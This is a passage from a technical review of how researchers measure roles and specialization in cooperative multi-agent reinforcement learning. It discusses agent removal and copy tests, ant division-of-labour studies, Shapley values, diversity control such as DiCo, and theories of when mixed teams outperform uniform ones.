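Team C's difference might still help under other conditions. In the flocking experiment by Bettini and colleagues, for example, a copy test during the calm phase could have shown no benefit from the agents' differences, although the shielding formation helped as soon as the wind returned. The test therefore needs to cover the range of conditions in which the team has to work.

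Copying needs some adjustment when agents share weights. If the network receives an agent index, the analyst can give both agents the same index. Without an index, the agents already have the same policy and differ only in what they observe, so the analyst has to change their observations, for instance by giving both the same starting position or history.

When a method has an explicit role variable, as ROMA and ACORM do, researchers can alter it in several ways. The simplest is to set the role to zero, but the network may never have received zero in training, so performance could drop even if the particular role hardly matters. Swapping the agents' current roles keeps the values realistic and the team's mix of roles unchanged, but gives each role to the wrong agent. Keeping each agent in its first role for the whole episode tests whether changing roles matters. ROMA's plots do not show how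 any of these interventions affects performance, and R3DM's substitution of teammates' roles measures only the effect on actions.

### Other reasons for a lower score

Removing an agent takes away its policy and also leaves the team with one fewer worker. If two identical all-rounders deliver five soups each, removing one halves the output even though there was no division of labour. A better control compares the effect of removing a supposed specialist with the effect of removing another agent.

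In *Targeted worker removal reveals a lack of flexibility in brood transport specialisation* (2024), McGregor, Uslu and colleagues removed brood carriers from groups of carpenter ants. They took two groups of 200 workers from each of six colonies. Twice a day they moved the warm part of the nest to the opposite end, which led some workers to carry the brood (larvae and pupae) there. On each of ten days, they removed from one group every worker they had seen carrying brood, and removed the same number of other workers from the control group.

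The control groups continued to move brood and became faster. In the treated groups, transport slowed, and on the tenth day all six failed to move any brood in at least one of the two sessions. When McGregor and colleagues returned the missing workers, transport resumed in every group. A shortage of workers cannot explain the difference, because the control groups had lost just as many.

McGregor and colleagues conclude that the remaining ants could not take over brood transport. But other workers kept carrying brood for days after the first removals. On average, transport stopped after 36.8% of the workforce had been removed, close to the 35.7% of control-group workers that carried brood at least once during the experiment. The removals seem to have continued until few workers willing to carry brood remained.

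Replacing one agent with a copy of another keeps the team the same size, but it can create new problems. Suppose two all-rounders share a narrow doorway, and one has learned to go first while the other waits. Two copies of the agent that goes first would block each other. The team depends on this difference, but it affects who passes through the door first, not who cooks. Counting soups lost to blocked movement separately from soups lost because nobody served would help distinguish this problem from a missing role.

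Agents can also learn arbitrary conventions for working together. One cook might leave finished soups at the left end of the counter because its partner collects them there. An equally good cook from another training run might use the right end. If the second cook replaces the first, deliveries will fall until the partner learns where to look. Swapping agents within a team of three or more can cause the same problem, since the other agents may expect a particular teammate to use a particular route.

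A sham exchange, which replaces an agent with another that has the same role, can measure how much of the loss comes from unfamiliarity. In a team with two cooks and two servers, the analyst could replace one cook with a copy of the other cook, then with a copy of a server. If the team delivers 4 fewer soups in both cases, the loss isn't evidence that it needs the cook's role in particular. If it delivers 1 fewer with the copied cook and 5 fewer with the copied server, about 4 soups depend on what distinguishes a cook from a server. In a team of two, where no teammate has the same job, a slightly earlier version of the same policy could serve as the control.

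Finally, an agent may be unable to serve only because its partner always served during training. Two copies of that agent would then fail together, though both might learn to serve with another hour of training. Tests on frozen policies therefore show what a trained team depends on, but not whether the task rewards specialists. Finding that out requires training some teams whose agents can learn different policies and others whose agents cannot.

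### Specialists that work no faster

*Specialization Does Not Predict Individual Efficiency in an Ant* (Dornhaus, 2008) tested whether specialists are better at their jobs than generalists, using 1,142 marked ants from 11 colonies. The tasks were carrying brood to a new nest, collecting honey solution, collecting dead flies and collecting sand grains for building. An ant's specialization on a task was the share of all its trips that it made for that task. Its efficiency was based on the average duration of its first two trips.

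Specialists were no faster than their nestmates at carrying brood or collecting either kind of food. They were slower at collecting sand, where specialization explained 13% of the variation in speed rank among nestmates in large colonies and 15% in small ones. Specialists did much of the work, but the most efficient workers did no more than others.

The slowest brood-carrying trip took over 40 times as long as the fastest, so there was plenty of variation that specialization could have explained. Trip duration may miss other advantages, such as larger loads or greater alertness to predators, although the sand grains had been sieved to a uniform size. Two trips per ant also give an unreliable estimate of individual skill, and an ant's two times were clearly correlated only for brood transport. The results do not rule out small benefits, but they make it unsafe to infer efficiency from specialization.

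In the removal experiment on carpenter ants, workers that often carried brood were no faster than those that seldom did, yet transport stopped when the regular carriers were removed. A team can therefore depend on a specialist simply because no other member does the job.

Size sometimes does affect how well workers do a task. *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, a review, finds little support for the idea that each size of worker is best at its own task, but it describes an experiment in which E. O. Wilson formed single-size groups of leafcutter ants. Ants of the size that usually cuts tough leaves cut them faster, relative to body weight, than larger or smaller ants. According to the review, though, nobody knows to what extent slower cutting would affect the colony as a whole.

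These results are a reason to measure skill and dependence separately in trained agents. Testing the cook and the server alone on both jobs shows which is better at each. Replacing one with a copy of the other shows whether the team needs both. A server may be no faster than the cook and still raise the team's output, because neither agent has to walk between two work areas.

### Putting a number on each agent's contribution

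Removing agents one at a time can miss contributions that depend on who else is present. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, therefore use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. If *v*(*S*) is the average reward of a group *S* taken from the *n* agents, the value of agent *i* is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

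where the sum covers every group without agent *i*. This equals the average amount that the agent adds when agents join the team in random order. The values of all agents add up to the full team's reward.

Shapley values describe contribution, and quite different teams can have the same ones. In the following invented examples, two agents always earn 10 together.

| Team | Reward of each agent alone | Shapley value of each | Loss if either leaves |
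|---|---|---|---|
| A cook and a server that cannot do each other's job | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Two all-rounders | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Two all-rounders in a kitchen that only one can use at a time | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Unlike the Shapley values, the loss after removal distinguishes the three cases. But even a loss of 10 does not prove that the agents need different policies. Two copies of the same policy could depend on each other just as completely if a counter separated them and each could reach only half the equipment.

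Most simulators do not allow an agent to be removed partway through an evaluation, so Heuillet and colleagues compared three substitutes in which the missing agent does nothing, acts at random or takes the action of a randomly chosen teammate. In Harvest, a game in which six agents collect apples without exhausting the trees, agents' estimated contributions differed by an average of 73.1 reward units between doing nothing and using a teammate's actions. This is a large difference, since the whole team earned about 450 and an equal share for five productive agents would be 90. They prefer doing nothing because an agent that moves at random can strip trees and harm its teammates.

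An agent that does nothing can still affect the others, unlike one that has been removed. If one of two robots in a narrow corridor stands still, it can block the other and appear more important than it is.

The most convincing result in Harvest came from removing an agent that had a Shapley value near zero and spent its time wandering. The team still earned about 450 without it, which is good evidence that the agent was idle. The other five agents had nearly equal values, and Heuillet and colleagues suggest this may show that tasks were well distributed among them. However, five interchangeable apple pickers would also have equal values, so the result does not show a division of labour.

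Exact Shapley values soon become impractical to compute as the number of agents grows. *n* agents can form 2<sup>n</sup> possible groups, or about a million for 20 agents, and each group needs many episodes. Heuillet and colleagues instead sample *M* random groups per agent and run each group once with the agent and once without it. For five agents and *M* = 1,000, this took about ten hours on a six-core processor. In a game with three equally fast predators chasing one prey, the estimates differed from the exact values by 5% on average.

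A cheaper measure comes from Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*. At every time step *t*, they copy the simulator, replace one agent's action with doing nothing and record the change in the team's reward. The average over *T* steps is

Agent Importance<sub>i</sub> = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> (*r*<sup>t</sup> − *r*<sub>−i</sub><sup>t</sup>).

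The number of calculations needed for Agent Importance grows in proportion to the number of agents. Computing Shapley values for a single step with 20 agents took roughly two hours. Mahjoub and colleagues tested Agent Importance in two environments, one with agents gathering food and the other with robots fetching shelves. They found strong correlations between Agent Importance, Shapley values and the individual rewards hidden from the agents. When they gave three food gatherers fixed strengths of 1, 2 and 3, Agent Importance ranked them correctly.

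Those environments suit a measure computed one step at a time, because an agent whose action triggers the reward has usually done the work that led to it. The measure would suit the kitchen less well, because the team receives its 20 points when somebody serves the soup. If the cook does nothing at that moment, the team still gets the points, and if the cook skips loading an onion, the reward at that step is zero either way. The formula would therefore give the server all the credit and the cook almost none. Making the cook do nothing for a whole episode would reveal its contribution.

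Uneven importance among agents can also be a fault. In the food-gathering task, each agent's strength and position change at random between episodes, so no agent should matter more than another on average. Teams with separate networks often relied on a few agents and earned less reward than teams with shared weights. Mahjoub and colleagues illustrate this with only one training run per method, but the point is plausible because the dominant agents had probably just learned more.

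On a simplified version of MMM2, units of the same type fell into groups that differed in importance. Mahjoub and colleagues connect this to ROMA's roles and explain that some Marines have to die early while others survive. Units stop earning reward when they die, so part of the difference in average importance reflects how long each unit lived. Comparing the units only while all are alive would show whether the survivors also did more useful work.

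*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2024) aims to find when an agent matters. It defines importance as the change in reward when an agent acts at random, and trains additional policies to choose which agents' actions to randomize at each time step. This accounts for links between agents and between time steps, but the random actions can cause damage themselves, as they did in Harvest.

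A measure from the 2022 paper on role diversity avoids interventions altogether. Hu and colleagues estimate an agent's contribution from *v<sub>i</sub>*, the future reward its own network predicts. The distance between two agents is

|*v*<sub>i</sub> − *v*<sub>j</sub>| / max(*v*),

and the team's contribution-based role diversity is the average over all pairs. It costs almost nothing to compute, since the trained networks already supply the values. The values come from VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX that adds up the agents' scores to estimate the team's reward.

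That addition makes the individual values ambiguous. Two agents with scores of 8 and 4 have a distance of 0.5. Adding 2 to every score of the first agent and subtracting 2 from every score of the second gives 10 and 2, with a distance of 0.8. The reverse gives 6 and 6, with a distance of 0. The sum is 12 in all three cases and each agent still prefers the same actions, so the training objective and the team's behaviour are also the same.

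QMIX did better than VDN on SMAC maps with a diversity below 0.1, and VDN did better on maps above 0.5, where Hu and colleagues advise against learned mixing networks. Without parameter sharing, VDN ended with a reward of 15.3 on one of the maps above 0.5, and QMIX with 3.6. But all three of those maps have the same team of four different units, facing three, four or five Zealots, so the pattern might be specific to that team. Even if it isn't, predicting which algorithm will work does not show what the agents contribute.

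### Labels for roles and attention between them

In some teams, the designer assigns the roles. Hong (2026), in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, studied how networks use assigned role labels in three-against-three SMACv2 battles. The team was a Marine labelled "Strike", a Marauder labelled "Vanguard" and a Medivac labelled "Support". Some of the networks used attention, which assigns each teammate a weight and passes on a weighted average of their information. The weights indicate which teammates a unit's network draws on most.

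The table gives average win rates and standard deviations over five seeds. The network in the second row lacks a step that compares teammates with one another before assigning weights.

| Network | Labels | Policies | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Yes | One per role | 79.4 ± 3.3 |
| Reduced attention | Yes | One per role | 65.6 ± 10.4 |
| Full attention | No | One shared | 65.4 ± 8.7 |
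| Ordinary network | Yes | One per role | 48.0 ± 15.5 |
| Ordinary network | No | One per role | 46.4 ± 4.9 |

The full attention network won 14.0 percentage points less often without labels. However, the version without labels also had one shared policy instead of three, so the change cannot be attributed to the labels alone, as Hong acknowledges. The comparison between the ordinary networks isolates the labels, and the difference of 1.6 points is well within the variation between seeds. This is unsurprising, because each of those networks controls only one role and its label never changes. In both comparisons, Hong trained new networks without labels. Shuffling the labels in a trained network would better test whether that network relies on them.

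Hong's main claim concerns the attention weights. On average, Strike gave Support a weight of 0.53 and Vanguard 0.47. Vanguard gave Strike 0.57, and Support gave Strike 0.63. Hong measures how concentrated these patterns are by the standard deviation of the entries in the weight matrix, and reports 0.246, compared with 0.055 for a similar matrix derived from the ordinary network. Hong says the measure is zero if a unit spreads its attention evenly.

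The standard deviation of the published average attention weights is 0.246 if it includes the three diagonal entries, which are zero because no unit attends to itself. Perfectly even attention would score 0.236 by the same calculation. Without the diagonal, the standard deviation is only 0.09. The reported ratio of 4.5 is therefore not good evidence that attention produced much more concentrated role patterns. Individual runs may have had stronger preferences, since the weights for Vanguard and Support varied by about 0.2 between seeds, but if so, those preferences differed from run to run.

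In a more informative check, Hong blanked out the information about one teammate at a time and measured how much the unit's action probabilities changed. After scaling, these changes correlated with the attention weights at 0.976. So the weights indicate whose information affects the unit's actions, though the test does not show whether using that information wins battles.

The study also shows how a result can change with the number of seeds. With three seeds, Strike appeared to attend mainly to Vanguard, but with five it attended more to Support in four of the runs, as Hong had predicted. If each run were equally likely to go either way, at least four out of five would favour Support 19% of the time. Four out of five runs also favoured Support with nine units on each side, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the average preference of 0.53 to 0.47 is still small.

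### What chance alone would produce

Any measure of roles needs a baseline, and the right baseline depends on the claim. To test whether a particular agent consistently does a particular job, the analyst can swap the agents' labels for whole episodes, as described earlier, but needs enough episodes. Two agents and five episodes give 32 ways to assign the labels. A perfectly consistent division and its mirror image are equally extreme, so even perfect consistency would arise by chance in 2 of 32 cases, or about 6%. With six episodes, this falls to about 3%.

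Running more episodes makes the result for that one team more certain, but it does not show that training usually produces such a team. Showing that requires comparing training runs, and a thousand battles with one set of trained policies still count as one run. Hong's experience shows that even three runs can suggest the wrong conclusion. Researchers should therefore repeat the four interventions on teams trained from several seeds and report the loss for each team.

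Untrained networks provide another comparison. Separate networks with random weights already have a positive policy distance, and k-means will divide an untrained role encoder's outputs into as many clusters as the analyst requests. An untrained encoder might also place units with similar health close together, because similar inputs often lead to similar outputs. Role clusters count as learned only to the extent that they differ from what the same analysis finds before training. ROMA's plots from MMM2, where the roles looked random at first, are an informal version of this comparison.

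If roles are a regular result of training, similar groups should form in different runs. The adjusted Rand index measures whether two clusterings agree more than expected by chance. It starts with the Rand index, the share of agent pairs that both clusterings treat the same way, either together or apart, and rescales it:

adjusted index = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Suppose one run groups four agents as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and another groups them as {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The two groupings agree on two of the six pairs of agents, so the Rand index is 0.33. There are three ways to split four agents into two pairs, so a random split would match the first run one time in three, and the expected Rand index is 0.56. The adjusted index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones, is therefore −0.5.

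Agents can have roles even when the index is low. If four agents are interchangeable, each run may produce two cooks and two servers but give the jobs to different agents. The analyst should then match clusters by what their members do, such as loading onions or serving soups, before comparing runs. Conversely, fixed starting positions or unit types can produce the same clusters in every run even if the agents have not learned to divide the work. Repeating the comparison with random starting positions would rule out the effect of position, and restricting it to units of one type would rule out the effect of unit type.

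## When a task rewards specialization

Copying and swapping agents shows what one trained team depends on, but a team can depend on having a cook and a server even where two all-rounders would have done better. Knowing what the task requires therefore helps researchers judge a measured role. If agents divide the work when the task gives them no reason to, the cause must be the training, chance or the measure. Researchers can find out what a task requires by training teams at several fixed levels of diversity and comparing their rewards. For some tasks, they can also predict from the reward or the layout whether specialists should have an advantage.

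### Holding diversity at a chosen value

Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Diversity Control, or DiCo, which keeps a team's SND at a value that the researcher chooses. It writes each agent's policy as a shared part plus a rescaled individual part:

π<sub>i</sub>(*o*) = π<sub>h</sub>(*o*) + (SND<sub>target</sub> / SND<sub>now</sub>) × π<sub>h,i</sub>(*o*).

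All agents share the network π<sub>h</sub>, and each agent *i* also has its own π<sub>h,i</sub>. SND<sub>now</sub> is the SND of the individual parts before rescaling. The sum applies to the means (and in one version the standard deviations) of the action distributions, not to sampled actions.

The shared part is the same for any two agents, so it cancels out of the distance between them. Multiplying the individual parts by a constant multiplies every distance by that constant, so the rescaled team has exactly the target SND. Suppose two agents' individual networks output 0.1 and −0.3 on every observation, which makes their SND 0.4. For a target of 1, DiCo multiplies both outputs by 2.5, giving 0.25 and −0.75, and the shared network then shifts both by the same amount. In practice, DiCo estimates SND<sub>now</sub> from recent training data and freezes the estimate after training, so a trained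 team may miss the target in unfamiliar situations.

CDS, described earlier, gives agents a bonus reward for being different. DiCo instead restricts the policies and leaves the task's reward unchanged, except when actions have limits. In that case, agents can evade the restriction, because differences between outputs beyond the limits count towards SND without changing what the agents do. Bettini and colleagues therefore penalize outputs beyond the limits.

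The target is an average over observations, so agents can differ a lot in some situations and hardly at all in others. In a navigation task with two agents and two goals, teams with a low target moved to the midpoint between the goals. With higher targets, each agent went to its own goal, and the two policies differed most in the area between the goals, where the agents have to move in opposite directions. Agents trained without a target sometimes also differed where both goals lay in the same direction, so part of such a team's SND can come from differences the task does not need.

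DiCo can also produce a team whose differences only lower its reward. When both agents had to reach the same goal, reward fell as the diversity target rose. With a target of 1, only one agent reached the goal, because the constraint forced the other to act differently.

In other tasks, training without a target produced too little or too much diversity. Each experiment in the table used three to five random seeds.

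| Task | Team without a target | Team with a better target |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents chase a third | SND of about 0.3; both run straight at the third agent | At 0.6, reward nearly doubles, and one agent cuts off escape routes |
| Four agents collect four pieces of food | Two agents sometimes pursue the same piece | At 6, each agent goes to a different piece |
| Four agents push a package from inside | Learns more slowly, with a higher SND | At 0 or 0.1, reaches the best reward sooner |

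If each of the two components of an agent's force ran from −1 to 1, four agents that stayed within those limits could not have an SND above 2.28, so reaching the target of 6 would require outputs beyond them.

These comparisons are better evidence than a correlation between SND and reward, because the researchers set the SND themselves. But the restriction applies throughout training, so it could help by making agents explore more widely, even if the finished team does not need its members to behave differently. Lifting the restriction late in training would help test this. If the agents then became more alike and kept their reward, the benefit would have come from exploration.

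### Four agents in a rowing boat

The rowing task mentioned earlier, with two agents on each side of a boat, is one of the few where a researcher can calculate the right SND in advance. The agents have to turn the boat to a given orientation, after which the program sets a new one. In the version that Bettini and colleagues used for training, each agent knows the boat's current and desired orientations but not which side it is on.

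Two of the six pairs of agents sit on the same side and should act identically. The other four should push in opposite directions with forces of 1 and −1, which are 2 apart. The best SND is therefore

(2 × 0 + 4 × 2) / 6 = 1.33.

Bettini and colleagues then trained teams with different targets, using three seeds each:

| Team | Result |
|---|---|
| SND held at 0 | Cannot solve the task |
| SND held at 0.5 | Lower reward than at 1.33 |
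| SND held at 1.33 | Highest reward, and faster learning than without a target |
| SND held at 2 | Lower reward than at 1.33 |
| No target | Ends with similar behaviour and a comparable SND, but takes longer |
| Shared network with an agent index | Settles on a lower reward |

Both too little and too much diversity hurt performance, but the two failures are weaker evidence about roles than they seem. An SND of 0.5 allows the two sides to be 0.75 apart on average. They could push with forces of 0.375 and −0.375, turning the boat with 37.5% of the greatest possible turning force. That team would divide the work in the same way as the best team but row more weakly.

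The agents cannot reach the target SND of 2 with their forces alone, because four forces between −1 and 1 have an SND of at most 1.33. Any SND above that has to come from outputs outside the range or from some agents acting more randomly than others. The poor result therefore does not show that the agents had specialized too much.

A team can have the correct SND even if the wrong agents work together. Suppose one agent from each side pushes forward at full strength and the other two push backward. The pushes on each side cancel and the boat does not turn, but the SND is again 1.33, so only the reward distinguishes this team from the best one.

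The best check on SND as a measurement is the team that had no target for how different its agents should be. Its SND still ended near the value calculated from the task.

### Football and hidden food

Most tasks do not allow such a calculation. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) instead tried several targets in simulated football. The learning team received a shared reward for scoring, a penalty for conceding and a smaller reward for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. It first learned to score on an empty pitch and then faced increasingly strong hand-programmed opponents. On the reported scale, 1 means the learning team scores in every match and −1 means its opponents do.

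With two players a side, teams that shared one policy mostly learned to chase the ball together. Teams without a diversity target did better but became more diverse than the best teams. For players who could move but not kick, a target SND of 0.2 worked best, while 0.1 and 0.5 were worse. Players who could kick could differ in more actions, and a target of 0.75 worked best for them. Some of the successful teams learned to pass, with one player running towards the goal before the ball arrived.

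With five players a side and no kicking, teams with a suitable target scored about 1, compared with 0.75 for teams with shared policies. With kicking, teams without a target failed to learn the task. The researchers used three seeds per setting. They compared several targets with only one version without a target, so choosing the best result favours the teams with a target, particularly where the differences are small.

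In some of the five-player teams, one agent became a goalkeeper. It stayed in its own goal and stopped attacks, and its policy was much further from its teammates' policies than theirs were from each other. Because both the behaviour and the distance matrix support this role, it is more convincing than one based only on a cluster in role space. A team with one shared policy could also develop a goalkeeper, although Bettini and colleagues say it cannot. Players in different positions have different observations, so a shared policy could make the player nearest its own goal stay back. Replacing the goalkeeper with a copy of another player would show how much the team depends on its goalkeeper.

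They also played their best diverse team, with a target of 0.2, against their best team with a shared policy in 10,000 matches. Both had scored almost every time against the programmed opponents. The diverse team had more possession and won 50.6% of the matches, with the rest split between draws and losses. Playing 10,000 matches measures the difference between these two teams precisely, but it still compares only one training result of each kind.

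In a further experiment, the players had different bodies: a large, slow goalkeeper, average defenders and small, fast attackers. Each team trained in a fixed formation and then started in a line in random order. The diverse players had tied their roles to their bodies and kept those roles wherever they started. The players with a shared policy had inferred their roles from their starting positions, so in the line they all followed the same strategy.

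The researchers also tested a task that depends on exploration. Four agents start where four corridors meet, with food at the end of each. The corridors' lengths are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2 : 3, the agents observe only their surroundings, and the team earns nothing until one of them finds food. This time the method set a minimum SND and allowed any higher value. Over six seeds, only teams with a high minimum explored all the corridors, and those with a minimum of 2 or more also learned faster at first. A shared network given an agent index did not achieve the same reward or speed.

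In this task, diversity spreads the four agents across different places, but they all do the same job, much like the agents trained with CDS in their four rooms.

A target SND fixes how much the agents differ, but not in what way. If reward peaks at a certain SND, some difference of that size helps under the training method used. Identifying that difference still requires the distance matrix, a record of which agent does what, and tests on the finished team.

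### When a mixed team can beat a uniform one

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, derive the need for different behaviour from the reward. Each of *N* agents divides one unit of effort among *M* tasks, and r<sub>ij</sub> is the effort that agent *i* puts into task *j*. The reward combines these efforts in two stages. An inner function *T* turns all agents' efforts on one task into a score for that task, and an outer function *U* turns the task scores into the team's reward:

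R = U(T(efforts on task 1), ..., T(efforts on task *M*)).

In a uniform team, every agent divides its effort in the same way. In a mixed team, each agent may choose its own division. The heterogeneity gain is the difference between the best rewards the two can reach:

ΔR = R<sub>het</sub> − R<sub>hom</sub>.

In theory the gain is never negative, because a mixed team can always copy the uniform one.

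Suppose two agents share a kitchen with two tasks, filling the pot and serving. The kitchen needs both, so the reward is the lower of the two task scores. Each task's score is the highest effort that any one agent puts into it, so a second agent's help adds nothing. If each agent splits one unit of effort equally between the tasks, both scores are 0.5 and the reward is 0.5. If one agent only fills the pot and the other only serves, both scores are 1 and the reward is 1, a gain of 0.5.

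Now suppose a task's score is the agents' average effort. Two all-rounders again earn 0.5. With a full-time cook and a full-time server, the average effort on each task is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, so they earn the same and the gain is zero. The table adds two more rules.

| Score of each task | Team reward | Two all-rounders | Two specialists | Gain ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest effort | Lower score | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
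| Average effort | Lower score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lowest effort | Lower score | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest effort | Higher score | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the gain is zero because a uniform team of two full-time cooks earns 1, the same as the specialists. Both teams do better than agents that split their effort.

The rules differ in what happens when the same total effort on a task becomes less evenly spread. Moving from efforts of 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 and 0 raises the highest effort, lowers the lowest and leaves the average unchanged. A function that rises with inequality is called Schur-convex, and one that rises with evenness is Schur-concave. The averages belong to both classes. Amir and colleagues prove three results for effort that agents can divide freely:

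- If the inner function is Schur-concave, the gain is zero.
- If the inner function is strictly Schur-convex and a higher score on any task always raises the reward, the gain is positive, unless every best uniform team puts all its effort into one task.
- If the outer function is strictly Schur-convex, the gain is zero, provided that task scores cannot be negative, a task without effort scores zero and the scores always add up to the same total.

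Specialists therefore have the clearest advantage when concentrated effort does most for each task but the team needs all the tasks done.

Agents can specialize even when the gain from specializing is zero. Under the second rule in the table, a cook and a server earn exactly as much as two all-rounders, so training can produce either team. If separate networks learn to divide the work under this rule, the division is real, although the task did not require it.

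The result also depends on whether agents can divide their effort. If each agent must choose one task at a time, a uniform team puts everyone on the same task. Under the average-effort rule, the other task then scores zero, so the uniform team earns 0, while the cook and server earn 0.5. Being unable to split effort is therefore enough to create a gain from specialization.

### Predictions against trained teams

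In the theory, "uniform" describes what agents do, not their networks. Two agents that share a policy are a mixed team if the policy sends one to the onions and the other to the serving area. When Amir and colleagues let agents with a shared network observe more of one another, the agents learned different behaviours, and the advantage of separate networks disappeared. A positive gain therefore means that the agents need to divide their effort, but they may not need different policies to do so.

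Whether a gain comes from dividing labour also depends on how the analyst defines the tasks. In a common test environment where agents collect food, suppose four items each need one agent. Agents that all go to the same item collect one item per step, while agents that spread out collect four. The gain is large, but all the agents do the same kind of work, so if the analyst counts "collecting food" as a single task, there is no labour to divide.

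Amir and colleagues first tested the predictions in a game in which agents choose their efforts once. With four agents and four tasks, the predicted gain was 0.75 for two of the rules when agents could divide their effort freely. Over nine seeds, separate networks beat shared ones by 0.69 and 0.72, slightly less than predicted, though the paper calls the match exact. When agents had to choose a single task, the measured gains equalled the predicted ones.

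In a second test, agents moved towards two goals, and their effort on a goal depended on how close they were to it. Each goal's score was the highest effort any agent made on it, and the reward was the lower of the two scores. Agents with a shared network went to the midpoint, while those with separate networks went to different goals. The gain was 0.21, less than the 0.5 in the simple calculation, because agents need time to reach their goals.

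Some measured gains were negative, which cannot happen in theory. With eight agents and eight tasks, separate networks scored 0.75 less on average than a shared network under a rule that rewards everyone for choosing the same task. The separate networks could have chosen the same task too, but they did not learn to do so during training. A measured gain therefore reflects both what the task rewards and what each kind of network learns easily.

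### Searching for tasks that need different agents

Where the theory does not apply, Amir and colleagues search for suitable environments with an algorithm called Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS). The researcher leaves some numbers θ in the environment adjustable, such as the shape of the reward. HetGPS then trains one team with separate networks and another with a shared network in the same environment. At intervals, it changes the environment to widen the difference between their returns G:

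θ ← θ + α ∇<sub>θ</sub>[G(separate networks) − G(shared network)],

where α sets the size of the change. Subtracting the gradient instead makes the search look for environments where separate networks bring no benefit. The main version calculates the gradient through the simulator, so it needs a simulator whose outcomes change smoothly with θ.

In the two-goal task, HetGPS could adjust two numbers, which set the shapes of the inner and outer functions. Both functions started as plain averages and could move gradually towards the highest or the lowest value. Over 13 seeds, HetGPS moved the inner function towards the highest value and the outer one towards the lowest, as the theory predicts. The search did not use the theory, so this result independently supports the theory, although the researchers let HetGPS adjust only those two numbers.

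HetGPS could widen the gap between separate and shared networks without finding a task that rewards specialized roles. It could find an environment where a shared network is merely hard to train, or where agents observe too little to work out their jobs. Letting the shared network observe more, as Amir and colleagues did in another test, would show whether the advantage of separate networks comes from the task or from limited observations.

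### Work that two agents cannot do side by side

Mieczkowski and colleagues start from the layout and equipment instead. They argue that specialists have an advantage when agents would get in each other's way if each did the whole task. They adapt Amdahl's law, which gives how much faster a program runs on more processors when part of it has to run in sequence.

Let f(*i*) be the fraction of the work that subtask *i* takes up, and let B<sub>i</sub> be the number of agents that can do it at once. Adding an *N*th agent speeds up that subtask by the factor

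s<sub>i</sub> = min(*N*, B<sub>i</sub>) / min(*N* − 1, B<sub>i</sub>),

and the predicted speed-up for the whole task, its parallelizability, is

S = 1 / Σ<sub>i</sub> (f(*i*) / s<sub>i</sub>).

With two agents, s<sub>i</sub> is 2 if both can do the subtask at once and 1 if only one can. Suppose a single agent needs 20 time steps per soup, and half of that work is done at a pot with room for only one agent. Then S = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/2) = 1.33, so two all-rounders would need 15 steps per soup.

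| Share of the work with room for only one agent | Predicted speed-up from a second all-rounder |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 25% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.33 |
| All | 1 |

The limit can come from equipment, such as the number of pots, or from space. Mieczkowski and colleagues measure spatial limits by how many of the shortest routes between places in the kitchen run through the same passage. A higher value means more congestion, so it has to be converted into a number of agents before it can be used in the formula.

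According to the model, the speed-up limits what a second all-rounder can add, but it does not measure what a team of specialists would produce. In the invented kitchen, a cook who spends 10 steps at the pot and a server who does the other 10 steps of work could finish a soup every 10 steps if hand-overs took no time. Two all-rounders could match this by taking turns at the pot, each doing the rest of its work while the other is there. Each would finish a soup every 20 steps, so together they would finish one every 10. The formula gives one every 15 steps because it does not allow for this alternation. A low speed-up therefore suggests that specialists will help, but the two teams still need to be compared directly.

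To test the prediction, Mieczkowski and colleagues trained pairs of agents in many Overcooked kitchens with different recipes, workstations and obstacles. They recorded how often each agent performed seven meaningful acts, such as picking up an onion, putting it in the pot or serving soup. Their specialization score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two agents' proportions of these acts. This measures division of labour better than the divergence between basic actions in *MEAL*, because it excludes walking.

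Like the task index, the score can reach its maximum of 1 when one agent does almost all the work. The researchers measured only the best-performing training run for each kitchen, so the scores do not show how often training led to specialists.

In the first experiment, specialization was moderately lower in kitchens with a higher predicted speed-up, but kitchen size obscured the relationship. When the second experiment controlled for kitchen size, the model predicted specialization with high accuracy. In the third, agents specialized more in larger state spaces, where they can encounter more situations.

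### Specialists that the task did not call for

In the third experiment, which matters most for interpreting roles, agents in larger state spaces tended to become specialists even where the theory favoured all-rounders. In such a kitchen, one agent may load all the onions and the other serve all the soup. The policy distance and the task index would both be high, and replacing the server with a second cook would stop deliveries. These results would correctly show a division of labour, but it would come from the learning algorithm rather than the needs of the task.

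To learn a whole recipe, an agent must discover every step, and the team is rewarded only when someone serves the soup. If one agent happens to load onions early in training, its partner can raise the team's reward just by learning to serve. Once each agent has learned its half of the task, neither gains anything from briefly trying the other half, although the team might earn more if both learned the whole task.

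The strength of this evidence depends on the prediction that all-rounders would do better. The formula underestimates all-rounders because it ignores turn-taking, so that error does not weaken the finding. But the formula also assumes that switching between subtasks takes no time. In a large kitchen, an all-rounder may have to walk a long way from the serving area back to the onions, and specialists may avoid that walk. The most direct test would be to program two competent all-rounders for the same kitchen and count their soups. If they delivered more than the trained specialists, training would clearly have produced the worse strategy.

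Training can also produce too little diversity, as it did for the two chasers trained without a target. Doubling their SND nearly doubled their reward. Agents can therefore have a low SND on a task where different behaviour would help, just as they can show a clear division of labour on a task that does not need specialists.

### How the two theories differ

| | Amir and colleagues | Mieczkowski and colleagues |
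|---|---|---|
| What decides | How the reward combines the agents' efforts | How far agents can work side by side |
| Alternative to specialists | Agents that all divide their effort in the same way | Agents that each do the whole task |
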